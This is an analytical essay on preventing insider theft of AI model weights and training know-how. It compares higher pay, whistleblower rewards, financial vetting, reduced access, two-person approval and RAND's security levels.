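A company that wants to know how a rival trains its models can hire someone who has done the work, and may then not need stolen documents. The recruit can legally bring general skills and judgement about which methods are worth trying. For a rich developer with plenty of chips, hiring has advantages over theft, because it avoids prosecution and the recruit can keep solving new problems after any stolen document would be out of date.

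A recruit cannot memorize a model's weights, which could be a trillion learned numbers, so the new employer would still have to train its own model. Lawful hiring is a poor substitute for theft when the buyer has enough chips to run an advanced model but not to train one, or wants to use one within weeks.

Hiring also fails when the people with the right skills refuse to move. A government under sanctions may be unable to attract them at any salary, but could still bribe one of them who prefers to stay in San Francisco.

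Some buyers want the insider's help as well as the stolen files. Karabasevic travelled to China to adapt the stolen code for Sinovel's turbines, according to Fox Business. Other buyers need the insider to stay with the employer. Operation Zero promised Williams further payments for updating the tools he sold, since a tool can stop working when a software company fixes the flaw it depends on. A buyer of model weights might make a similar arrangement, because the developer will probably release a better model within months. Repeated copying would earn the insider more money but give the employer more chances to detect it.

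The large lawful offers may therefore reduce theft of know-how by rival developers more than theft of weights. Hiring works worst for buyers such as hostile states and criminal groups, which may also care less about breaking the law.

### The cost of outbidding

An employer that tries to outbid a buyer has two disadvantages. An insider who steals loses their pay only if caught, and the employer does not know whom the buyer will approach.

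If an insider has a 20% chance of being caught, each extra dollar of pay they would forfeit if caught raises the smallest bribe they would accept by 20 cents. Raising that bribe by $1 million therefore takes $5 million more in forfeitable pay. If 1,000 people could steal the asset, the company would have to provide $5 billion, and the buyer could cancel the effect by offering one of them $1 million more.

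If *N* people have access, an employer must add a total of *N* × *d*/*p* in forfeitable pay to raise each person's reservation bribe by *d*. The table shows this total when *d* is $1 million.

| People with access | Detection probability 0.2 | Detection probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| 100 | $500 million | $200 million |
| 20 | $100 million | $40 million |

If the authorities confiscated the bribe whenever they caught the thief, the multiplier would be (1 − *p*)/*p*. At a detection probability of 0.2, the company would then need $4 billion for 1,000 insiders instead of $5 billion.

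The company would have to keep these totals at risk at all times, so it would need to replace shares as they vest. With a steady flow of grants that vest evenly over four years, about half of the last four years' grants are unvested at any moment. To keep $5 million at risk per person, the company would have to grant each person $2.5 million a year, or $2.5 billion a year for 1,000 people. That would be on top of ordinary stock pay, which reportedly averages $1.5 million per employee at OpenAI. If each grant instead vested all at once after four years, $1.25 million a year per person would be enough, but the long wait would make recruitment harder.

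A company could also put pay at risk without raising it much, by replacing cash with shares that vest later. Staff would want compensation for the delay and the risk. If they valued a dollar of deferred shares at 80 cents, the company would need to offer $6.25 million of shares to replace $5 million of cash, an extra $1.25 million per person. But this would work only for people who already earn that much in cash, and few people with access to the weights are likely to earn that much.

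Larger grants also help a company recruit and keep good staff, and Anthropic and OpenAI already have strong reasons to offer them, so not all of this spending would be for security. The arithmetic shows only that giving everyone larger grants is an expensive way to deter theft.

A rich buyer could offer much more than $1 million. One that would otherwise spend $200 million training its own model might reasonably offer $50 million for the weights. At a detection probability of 0.2, each insider would need to have $250 million at risk to make that offer unattractive. For 1,000 insiders, the total would be $250 billion.

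### What higher pay still achieves

Higher pay can be useful even if the employer can't outbid every buyer. The engineer in the earlier example had a reservation bribe of $0.99 million, so Kriuchkov's reported $1 million offer would have been just enough. If the engineer's share grant had been twice as large, the same offer would have failed.

Kriuchkov's group could have offered more, but a $4 million bribe would have used up everything it hoped to extort. Higher pay can put insiders out of reach of small criminal groups and start-ups, even if states and very large companies can still afford them. But a broker that resells to several customers can pay more than any one of them would. The US Treasury says that Operation Zero resold Williams's tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to MeriTalk. In February 2026, the US government imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, the first under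 a law against trade-secret theft, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Sanctions may make it harder for such a broker to find customers and pay its suppliers.

Higher pay also makes it harder for a buyer to find someone willing. Suppose that, out of every 100 insiders, one would accept an offer, 20 would report it and the other 79 would refuse without reporting it. A buyer who approaches people at random until someone accepts or reports has a 1 in 21 chance of success, or about 4.8 per cent. If higher pay halves the number who would accept, the chance falls to about 2.4 per cent.

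The buyer can raise the offer in response, but a very large payment is harder to disguise as a consulting fee and might prompt more people to report it. If 40 in 100 people would report the offer instead of 20, and one in 100 still accepted, the buyer's chance of success would again be about 2.4 per cent.

Skilled recruiters look for people with debts, grievances or personal connections. If a quarter of the people they select would accept and a tenth would report them, recruiters who kept trying until one or the other happened would succeed about 71 per cent of the time. Kriuchkov failed even though he chose an acquaintance who had emigrated from Russia. It is unclear whether pay had anything to do with that, since the employee may have just thought the plan was wrong.

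The risk of being reported also doesn't deter an insider who contacts the buyer first. Williams did this in April 2022, using a false name and an anonymous email account. More than half of the spies in the PERSEREC database also volunteered. Operation Zero later advertised prices of $200,000 to $20 million for some tools that break into mobile phones, so other insiders could see what their employer's secrets might sell for without contacting anyone. If a public market for stolen model weights developed, employers would lose much of the protection they get from buyers having to search for sellers.

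### Threats against an insider or their family

Some buyers can threaten people instead of paying them. In 2017, Chinese agents brought an 82-year-old man to the United States to pressure his son, a former official living in New Jersey, to return to China. In 2023, a New York jury convicted three men over the wider campaign against the family. The case did not involve stolen technology, but a state could use the same method to make an engineer copy a file.

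Coercion was rarely the main motive of the spies in Herbig's study, but it may be more common among spies who haven't been caught, since a coerced insider leaves no suspicious payments to trace. AI companies also employ many people with relatives abroad, and a foreign government can reach those relatives more easily than it can reach the employees.

In these cases, the employer is competing with a threat. An engineer whose brother might go to prison is unlikely to refuse the demand because of another $5 million in unvested shares. The person making the threat can also make it worse while spending almost nothing, but the employer would have to give larger grants to everyone with access.

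Visible wealth may attract threats. In January 2025, kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ledger, and cut off one of his fingers while demanding a ransom. Employees of a newly listed AI company are also publicly known to be rich, and a kidnapper could demand its model weights instead of money.

Money can help some threatened employees, for example by paying for relatives to move somewhere safer. But the employee needs cash right away, which unvested shares do not provide, and the government must let the relatives leave.

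## Paying for reports and checking employees' finances

Larger share grants are an expensive way to deter theft, so an employer could instead spend money on catching thieves, by rewarding colleagues who report them or checking employees' finances for signs of trouble.

The engineer with the $2 million grant had a reservation bribe of $0.99 million, based on a detection probability of 0.2 and a loss of $4.95 million if caught. Suppose a reward adds a separate 10 per cent chance that a colleague will expose the theft. The engineer now escapes only if security and colleagues both miss the theft, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. The detection probability therefore rises to 0.28, and the reservation bribe rises to $1.39 million.

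That $0.40 million increase is larger than the $0.30 million gained by doubling the grant. Doubling the grants of 1,000 people would cost $2 billion, whereas the company would pay even a $5 million reward only after a useful report. The reward also deters an engineer who has already decided to resign. It raises that person's reservation bribe from $0.60 million to $0.84 million, while a larger grant would not change it.

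### Rewards for reporting spies

In October 1994, about eight months after the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, Congress extended its rewards for information on terrorism to cover espionage. Under section 3071 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2010), the Attorney General may reward anyone whose information leads to a spy's arrest or conviction in any country, or helps prevent an act of espionage. Without a reward for prevention, a colleague might earn more by waiting to report a theft until it was complete.

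The Attorney General decides who receives a reward and how much. Congress removed a $500,000 ceiling on rewards in 2002. Officials who obtain information through their duties cannot claim a reward for it. Other informants and their families may enter the witness protection programme.

The scheme may not cover the theft of model weights. It defines espionage by a list of offences that mostly concern defence secrets and classified communications. The list does not include economic espionage or theft of trade secrets, the crimes prosecutors charged Linwei Ding with. Someone who reported a colleague for copying weights might therefore qualify only if the weights counted as defence information.

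Little public evidence shows whether these rewards produce useful reports. John Walker's former wife turned him in a decade before the rewards existed. The United States reportedly paid $7 million for the file on Robert Hanssen, which suggests that money can bring out decisive evidence, but the payment went to a former Russian intelligence officer rather than one of Hanssen's colleagues.

### The SEC's whistleblower awards

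The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, publishes much more about its rewards. It pays people who voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in financial penalties. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) puts the total award in each case at 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. Informants would therefore share between $2 million and $6 million if the SEC collected $20 million, and receive nothing if it failed to collect any money.

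The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 whistleblowers in fiscal 2025, an average of about $1.25 million each. The following year it awarded more than $158 million to 65 whistleblowers, according to National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026).

Most tips earn no reward. The SEC received about 27,000 in fiscal 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. It refused awards to 275 claimants and barred five from the programme for frivolous claims. Whistleblowers' lawyers say AI is now causing a surge of tips, according to *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026).

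A company that paid for reports of theft could have a similar problem on a smaller scale, and each mistaken tip would put a colleague under suspicion. It could reduce the harm by paying only when access logs or other evidence confirmed a report, and by keeping the accused person's name confidential until then. It would also have to watch for employees who faked an approach from a buyer to report it.

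### Who exposes corporate fraud

The number of awards does not show how much wrongdoing would have stayed hidden without them. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009; journal version 2010) provides better evidence. It covers 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, and uses about 800 news articles on each to work out who first exposed it.

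Employees exposed 17 per cent of the frauds, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. Employees had an advantage because they came across evidence in their ordinary work. An engineer's colleagues are in a similar position to notice an odd request for access or an unfamiliar device.

Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds at healthcare companies but only 14 per cent elsewhere. Rewards probably explain much of this difference. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the federal government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered, and the government pays for a large part of American healthcare. Employees who won such cases in the sample received $46.7 million on average.

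The gap remained after the researchers allowed for regulation and for how hierarchical companies in each industry were, though healthcare may differ in other ways. Weak lawsuits were no more common in healthcare than elsewhere, which is reassuring about false accusations. That reassurance may not extend to hotline tips, because anyone can send one in a few minutes, whereas a lawsuit takes years and requires a lawyer.

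Legal protection alone seems to achieve less. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened whistleblowers' protection against dismissal, the share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18 to 13 per cent, although the study covered only a short period after the change. Of the employees whose names became known, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, protects staff who report certain serious risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, but offers no reward.

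A company is the victim when its model weights are stolen, so it has less reason to punish an employee for reporting the thief. The risk of retaliation is greater if the suspect is senior. Peter Williams's employer put him in charge of investigating a leak that he had caused, so a colleague who suspected him would have needed a way to report him to someone else.

Rewards may also discourage people from committing fraud. Lee studied state versions of the False Claims Act that took effect between 1987 and 2010. A company became exposed to a state's law if the state's pension fund held its shares, so Lee could compare exposed companies with others. Chicago Booth Review's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* reports that the laws can help deter fraud. However, large frauds usually need several people's cooperation or silence, while a lone engineer with access to the weights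 may need neither unless the company requires two people to approve a copy.

### Shares and silence

Paying staff in shares may make them less willing to report wrongdoing. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, found that companies accused of misreporting their finances granted ordinary staff more options during the misreporting than at other times, and more than other companies did. The sample contained 784 cases at 663 companies, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016).

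Fortune (2017) reported that, among companies accused of financial misreporting, those that no insider reported had granted 78 per cent more options than the others (an average of 2.44 per cent of the company's shares, compared with 1.37 per cent). Misreporting usually inflates the share price, so employees with options gain while it continues. Call and his colleagues think managers used the options partly to keep staff quiet.

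Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, calls the evidence "largely circumstantial" and wants further research to rule out other explanations. For example, a fast-growing company might grant many options because it is hiring, and separately exaggerate its results to keep investors interested. Shares could even encourage reporting, because shareholders benefit when someone stops a fraud early, as *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* points out.

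At an AI company, the effect probably depends on what the employee has to report. A colleague who is about to copy the weights threatens the value of everybody's shares, which gives a well-paid employee a reason to speak up. If the theft has already happened, a report might make it public. If the news cut the share price by 10 per cent, an employee with $6 million in shares would lose $600,000. A $1 million reward would more than cover that loss, but a $50,000 one would not.

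Employees who own shares may be most reluctant to tell a regulator that the company's security is poor, because such a report could lower the share price even if nobody had stolen anything. Senior managers usually hold the most shares, so they have the strongest financial reason to keep a theft quiet, especially just before a stock-market listing or a company share sale. A reporting channel would be more credible if reports also went to someone whose wealth did not depend on the share price.

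### Debt, unexplained wealth and continuous vetting

Employers can also check for financial trouble without waiting for a colleague to notice it. US officials who decide on security clearances follow Guideline F, which covers financial considerations. Its warning signs include unpaid debts, spending beyond one's means, unfiled tax returns and hidden gambling losses. Someone deep in debt may be tempted to raise money illegally, and officials may take a history of unpaid bills as evidence of poor judgement or self-control.

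The guideline also covers wealth that a person's known income cannot explain, since it could come from espionage. Officials can still clear someone who has debts if the cause was largely outside the person's control, such as illness, divorce or redundancy, and the person has acted responsibly since.

The government used to recheck most clearance holders only every five or ten years. It now uses continuous vetting, in which automated searches of credit, criminal, travel and other records alert investigators to changes. The Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders by late 2021.

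Fischer's *Espionage* gives one reason to keep checking people after hiring them. In the Project Slammer research programme, psychologists and counterintelligence specialists interviewed 30 convicted American spies and found that none had taken a position of trust intending to spy. Prisoners have a reason to say they started out honest, and Ana Montes, whom the FBI caught later, was already working for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency. But if the pattern broadly holds, checking people only when they join will miss most future spies.

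Fischer doubted that anyone would ever predict espionage accurately. In 1985 a government commission asked for research to show that the grounds for refusing clearances were connected with the risk of betrayal. The PERSEREC database was part of the response, but it can't establish that connection because it has no comparison group.

### Distress, greed and conviction

Financial checks are most likely to identify employees in financial distress, as Ames was before he first sold secrets, because unpaid debts appear in credit records. An employer that discovers a debt early can help the employee pay it. But employees who expect to lose their access over a debt have a reason to hide it, and a buyer's cash would help them do so.

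Greed is harder to detect than financial trouble because a greedy person may pay every bill on time. Any evidence appears only after a buyer has paid. Most known spies received so little money that a search for unexplained wealth would have found little.

Ames's spending was suspicious because he earned less than $70,000 a year. An engineer who has just sold $8 million of shares could spend a $1 million bribe without attracting attention. Unexplained wealth is therefore a more useful sign among contractors, support staff and others who own few shares. It is also of little use for catching an engineer who takes files to start a company, because the profit may come years after the engineer leaves.

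Financial checks would probably miss people who act from conviction, such as Montes and Theodore Hall, because there may be no payments to find.

### One thief among 2,000 employees

Even a very accurate check would mostly flag honest people. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, one of whom is a thief, and its check flags 90 per cent of thieves and 5 per cent of everyone else. It will flag about 100 honest employees (0.05 × 1,999) and has a 90 per cent chance of flagging the thief. The chance that a particular flagged person is the thief is

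0.9 / (0.9 + 99.95) ≈ 0.9 per cent

The table shows what happens if the company improves the check or uses it on fewer people. Each row assumes one thief among those checked.

| Who is checked, and how | Honest employees flagged | Chance that a flagged person is the thief |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000, wrongly flagging 5% | 100 | 0.9% |
| All 2,000, wrongly flagging 1% | 20 | 4.3% |
| All 2,000, counting only people flagged by two independent 5% checks | 5 | 14% |
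| Only the 50 people who can copy the weights, wrongly flagging 5% | 2 or 3 | 27% |

The second check has to use different evidence, because looking at the same credit record twice would repeat the same mistakes. Access logs might clear most of the people with debts.

The 90 per cent figure is far higher than the espionage research supports. The 2017 PERSEREC database records debt trouble for only about a third of spies. If 10 per cent of honest employees have similar trouble, a check for debt at the same company would flag 200 honest people and have a one in three chance of flagging the thief. A flagged person would have less than a 0.2 per cent chance of being the thief.

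Most companies of this size may have no thief. At the 1985 rate of known espionage (about one active spy per 123,000 people with clearances), even the more accurate check would be right about only one in 6,800 people flagged. Repeated checks also add false alarms. If 5 per cent of honest employees were flagged at random each year, about 19 per cent would be flagged at least once in four years.

A flag is still useful for deciding whose access logs to review or who might need financial help, because neither step does much harm if the person is innocent. But if the company dismissed an innocent engineer with $1.5 million in unvested shares, the engineer would lose all of it even though the company could not prove any wrongdoing.

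### Privacy, national origin and distrust

Private companies have less access to their employees' finances than the government does. The 1994 law that created the espionage rewards also required people with access to classified information to consent to investigators seeing their financial records. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, a private employer needs an employee's written permission to get their credit report from a reporting agency, and must give the employee a copy before using it to dismiss them.

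California limits employee credit checks to certain jobs, including ones with access to trade secrets, so an AI company could probably use them for people who handle model weights. But a credit report mainly shows debts and leaves out bank balances, cryptocurrency and money held by relatives. Requiring employees to disclose that information would be much more intrusive, and California's constitutional right to privacy also applies to private employers.

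Federal law generally forbids employers from discriminating by national origin, with a narrow exception for some national-security jobs. Looking more closely at employees from particular countries is also a poor way to find a thief. If 500 of the 2,000 employees had ties to a country of concern and the thief was certain to be one of them, the other 499 would still be innocent.

The US Justice Department's China Initiative, launched in November 2018 to combat economic espionage and trade-secret theft, shows the harm that can follow. Many of its cases accused academics of hiding links with Chinese institutions. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after his arrest. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, a professor at the University of Tennessee, after a jury failed to reach a verdict.

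MIT Technology Review identified 148 defendants and reported in December 2021 that nearly 90 per cent were of Chinese heritage. Prosecutors had convicted only about a quarter of the defendants, although some were abroad and other cases were still pending. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Its national security chief said he had found no racial bias in the decisions to prosecute, but accepted that grouping the cases under one name had contributed to a harmful perception of bias.

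The initiative also frightened people nobody had accused. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 US-based scientists of Chinese descent, and 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as researchers, while 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. These percentages may be too high, because worried scientists may have been more likely to respond.

Greenberg's findings on fair treatment suggest that an AI company could reduce resentment by explaining its checks, applying them to everyone with the same access and letting employees correct mistakes. Unequal checks could also discourage useful reports. For example, an engineer whose relatives abroad have received threats may be afraid to tell the security team if the team already treats having foreign relatives as suspicious.

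## Security design for model weights

Most people flagged by financial checks are honest, so a company can't count on identifying a thief in advance. But it can design its systems so that even a dishonest employee whom nobody suspects has little chance of copying the weights.

### Why the number of people with access matters most

Suppose *N* people could copy the weights, and each has a probability *q* of agreeing to steal them in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody agrees is

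(1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>

The table starts with 1,000 insiders who each have a 0.1 per cent chance of agreeing.

| Situation | People with access | Chance per person | No thief in one year | No thief in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 0.1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| Better pay halves each person's chance | 1,000 | 0.05% | 61% | 8% |
| Company cuts access | 50 | 0.1% | 95% | 78% |
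| Both | 50 | 0.05% | 98% | 88% |

The 0.1 per cent figure is invented, and the true figure could be far lower. But when the overall risk is small, it is roughly *N* × *q*, so giving access to a twentieth as many people cuts the risk to about a twentieth, whatever *q* is. To achieve the same with pay alone, the company would have to cut each person's chance of stealing to about a twentieth. None of the experiments on wages and theft found an effect of that size.

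The formula assumes that each person's decision is independent of everyone else's. That is probably not quite true, because a scandal or a round of redundancies can anger many employees at once. Suppose each person's chance of stealing is 0.05 per cent in nine years out of ten and 0.55 per cent in the tenth. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but in the bad year a company with 1,000 insiders would have only a 0.4 per cent chance of avoiding theft, compared with 76 per cent for a company with 50.

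Cutting access could also make the remaining people more attractive targets, since a buyer who learns their names can concentrate on them. If that raised each person's chance of agreeing from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, the company with 50 insiders would still have a 78 per cent chance of a year without a thief. Each person's chance would have to reach about 2 per cent for the company to face the same risk as with 1,000 insiders at 0.1 per cent.

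The count of insiders has to include everyone who could obtain the file, not only researchers with permission to open it. Administrators control the servers, some engineers can change the code that protects the weights, and a cloud provider's staff may be able to reach the machines. A company that removed 950 researchers from its list but overlooked 200 administrators would have 250 insiders rather than 50, and its chance of a year without a thief would be 78 per cent rather than 95.

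### RAND's five security levels

The best-known framework for protecting weights, from RAND's 2024 study, defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should usually stop. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Main measures that affect insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access only for relevant groups of staff, with a log of who used it |
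| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept on servers, regular searches for stray copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Caps on access, two-person approval, restricted interfaces, regular screening |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, stricter vetting, logs that nobody can alter |
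| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network, no one working alone, personal protection for key staff |

SL2 leaves insiders out of its threat model, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. The whole development team can have access to the weights at SL2, so hundreds of people could be able to copy them at a company that meets the standard.

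SL3 is the first level designed to stop insiders. RAND suggests that no more than 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits what comes out. At most 50 should work with the weights directly, on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. Everyone with access has to renew it periodically. The company checks the background of every employee and, every six months, screens those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems.

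At SL4, the company vets people with direct access to the weights much as the US government vets those who handle nuclear weapons. It also tells employees how to report a suspect to an outside body, such as the FBI, if the suspect is a senior official, as Peter Williams was. The security team can refuse requests from developers, product managers or executives to weaken its rules.

SL5 adds guards and counterintelligence support for senior officials and anyone who handles sensitive material. This is one of the few measures that would help an employee who was being threatened. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

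The experts whom RAND consulted largely agreed about the first two levels but not about the highest ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough to stop every kind of attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure without an aggressive cut, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. The calculation above supports the advocates of a cut on how much the number matters, but it doesn't address whether a company's researchers could still do their jobs.

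RAND's lists of measures for the five levels include telling staff that the company monitors their use of the weights and will prosecute anyone who tampers with them, but the lists do not include pay. In the earlier condition for stealing, *b* > *pL*, this warning raises the employee's estimate of *p* and makes the legal part of *L* more vivid.

### Making theft hard for one person

Two-person approval prevents anyone from copying the weights, or changing the code that protects them, without a colleague's consent. If 50 people have access and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of agreeing to steal in a given year, the chance that at least one agrees is 4.9 per cent, but the chance that at least two do is only about 0.12 per cent. With 1,000 people, the chance of at least two is 26 per cent, so two-person approval doesn't replace a short access list.

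The independence assumption matters even more here. A thief who needs an accomplice will look for one, or for a colleague who approves requests without reading them. If a thief had a 5 per cent chance of succeeding this way, that route alone would give the company with 50 insiders a risk of about 0.24 per cent a year, twice the risk from two people independently deciding to steal. At SL4, RAND therefore requires any change to the code that guards the weights to wait at least 24 hours, so that several people can see it and object.

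Two-person approval also makes theft more expensive for a buyer. If each insider would accept no less than $0.99 million, the buyer must pay at least $1.98 million and trust two people not to report the offer. Higher salaries may make the second person harder to recruit, if Chen and Sandino's findings on convenience-store workers who steal together apply to engineers.

Because the weights file is so large, the company can also slow theft by limiting how much data leaves the servers. RAND gives the example of a researcher with a monthly quota of one gigabyte. If the weights take up a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), the researcher would need more than 83 years to copy them all out.

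The quotas give less protection than this suggests, because a thief might not need the whole file at full precision. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size. One researcher would need a little over eight years to take that much, but 50 researchers who pooled their quotas would need only two months. The company therefore has to limit the total as well as each person's share. One of RAND's suggestions is to let out a total of less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year, which is 10 gigabytes for this model. Fifty quotas of a gigabyte a month would allow 600 gigabytes a year, which would suit only a much larger model.

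A limit on total outgoing data is also hard to apply to the servers that answer customers. If ten million people each receive 2,000 words a day, or about 12 kilobytes, the service sends out 120 gigabytes a day. This may partly explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about the idea. Some considered it an extremely useful way to prevent theft, and others thought it ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. A company running a public service can instead limit the interface to accepting text and returning the model's output.

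Some research needs unrestricted access to the weights. The company can allow this on computers with no outside connection, in a room that people can't enter or leave with electronic devices. This is inconvenient, and its security depends on how well the company can detect small devices.

Confidential computing, a newer method, keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip that runs only code the company has approved. Even an administrator who controls the server can't read them. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly on the method's value. In mid-2024, however, it was not ready for widespread use, and the versions available for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks.

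Access logs make a theft easier to detect and trace, though they don't block it. The people who appear in the logs must not be able to edit them, and someone outside their team should review the logs. Logs also make pay a stronger deterrent. The engineer in the earlier example would lose $4.95 million if caught. If good logs raised the chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.6, the engineer's reservation bribe would rise from $0.99 million to $2.97 million, and each extra dollar of unvested shares would add 60 cents to it instead of 20.

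Colleagues sometimes notice a problem before it appears in the logs. RAND cites US Defense Department research on employees convicted of removing information, which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest. But they were looking back after a conviction, when ordinary behaviour can seem suspicious. A company might also place a fake copy of the weights where no employee has a reason to go, and investigate anyone who opens it, though many experts doubt that such traps work.

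### Where pay fits

A short access list makes it more practical to use pay as a deterrent. Raising each person's reservation bribe by $1 million would require $5 billion in forfeitable pay for 1,000 insiders but $250 million for 50. The company could supplement its technical controls by giving these 50 people larger grants that they would forfeit if caught stealing.

The company should define the offence narrowly, for example as the unauthorised copying or disclosure of weights. OpenAI put its critics' equity at risk with a broader forfeiture clause in its old exit terms. An independent arbitrator could decide whether the company had proved a theft. During an investigation, the company could remove the suspect's access and pause vesting, then restore the missed shares if it found no proof.

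Requiring proof before the company can take unvested shares protects innocent employees but weakens the deterrent. In the earlier example, the company had a 30 per cent chance of suspecting the engineer and a 10 per cent chance of proving the theft. If it needs proof to take the $1.5 million of unvested shares, the engineer's expected loss from those shares falls from $0.45 million to $0.15 million. Better logs could make up the difference by raising the chance of proof to 30 per cent.

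Forfeiture also needs an exception for employees who confess. Otherwise, a blackmailer who had tricked an employee into copying one file could use the threat of losing $1.5 million in shares to demand more files. An employee who could confess promptly and keep the shares would be much harder to blackmail. The company could limit the exception to employees who confess before it discovers the breach and who have not handed over any weights.

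When someone resigns, the company should end any access they no longer need and review their activity over the previous 90 days. That period would have covered both the copying in the Levandowski case and the copying that xAI alleges Li did. Permissions that expire every week would also help, because an employee who had finished with a project would lose access to it before resigning.

Share sales and large vesting dates also call for an access review, since many employees can suddenly afford to leave. Selling shares is not a sign of guilt, so the company could check everyone's access before such a date, not just the sellers', and remove whatever they no longer need. At a listed company, where staff can sell more often, the release dates in a lock-up agreement could prompt the same review.

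These reviews give employees a reason to hide their plans to leave. A researcher who expects to lose interesting work as soon as they mention another job may say nothing until the last day. The company can reduce this problem by continuing to pay departing employees and vest their shares throughout the notice period, even after removing their access.

Employees also need a fair way to complain about pay, promotion or the company's conduct, because resentment can lead to theft and a larger grant may not remove it. The manager who caused the complaint should not be the one who hears it. In its safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises that staff can report possible breaches anonymously, choose between more than one recipient and be protected from retaliation. If the complaint concerns the officer responsible for the policy, at least one recipient will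 be a board member. The policy does not set up a similar route for disputes over pay, which may be a more common source of resentment.

### Keeping know-how

An employer can cancel a former employee's account so that they can't open the weights file, but they will still remember what they learned. Departures are therefore a much greater threat to know-how than to weights, and paying people to stay does more to protect know-how than weights.

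Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's framework to know-how in July 2026, adding five levels that build on those for weights. They identified 44 ways outsiders could obtain know-how. The people they consulted rated human spying and weaknesses in the company's staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker. Many leaks involve no theft, because an employee can accidentally reveal a method in a conference talk or a casual conversation.

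The main recommendation is to divide knowledge into compartments, so that fewer people know a complete method. Suppose a company has five important techniques and 200 researchers. If everyone knows all five, a rival can learn them by hiring or bribing one person. If the researchers are instead split into five teams of 40 that each know one technique, the rival needs someone from every team. Managers who oversee several teams would still know more than one technique, so they would be the most valuable people to recruit and would need the closest protection.

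At the third level for know-how, a company formally classifies its information, separates its networks and runs an insider-risk programme. The two highest levels would change everyday research much more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect them to require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication, some of which could take years to prepare.

The value of retaining staff depends partly on how fast methods improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival a year behind could cut the cost of a $300 million training run to about $106 million by learning everything it had missed. One recruit would bring only part of that knowledge, and the rival would probably have discovered some of it already.

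Vesting is only a partial solution because an employee who waits four months for more shares takes their knowledge elsewhere four months later, but may also learn newer methods in that time. The company could prevent this by moving departing researchers to less sensitive work, or by paying them through a long notice period without giving them new secrets.

Keeping a discontented employee longer can even increase the risk of weight theft. If a discontented administrator needs access to the weights file to do their job, the company may be safer if they leave.

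### Slower research, harder recruitment and resentment

Restrictions on weights take up researchers' time. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work needs full access to the weights, so it would not meet SL3's rules outside an isolated network. If approvals and awkward tools took up 5 per cent of 500 researchers' time, the company would lose the work of 25 people, worth $50 million a year if each receives $2 million in salary and shares. This is much less than the cost of outbidding a rich buyer, but a company racing to release its next model may care more about the delay than the money.

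A well-designed interface lets many researchers keep running experiments after the company has removed their direct access to the model weights. Separating projects from each other is harder to make convenient, because researchers often solve problems by discussing them with people on other projects. Teams that can't talk to each other may also repeat the same failed experiments.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more when a company protects know-how than when it protects weights, because protecting know-how means restricting conversations, documents and travel across much of the company. These restrictions could also make hiring harder. A researcher with several large offers may prefer a company that allows remote work and conference talks, so the stricter company may have to pay more.

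Removing access can offend people even when their pay stays the same, because they may take it as a loss of trust or status. The company can reduce the offense by basing access on current tasks, applying the same rule to executives, and explaining it to everyone affected.

### What developers say about insiders

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. These policies describe intended protections in general terms, and outsiders cannot use them to check how many people can access the weights.

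In October 2024, Anthropic described plans to require several people to approve access to model weights, make that access temporary, and give researchers tools that did not expose the weight file. It also planned to compartmentalize training techniques. These plans, which the company called non-binding, were part of its preparations for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a level on Anthropic's own scale that is distinct from RAND's SL3.

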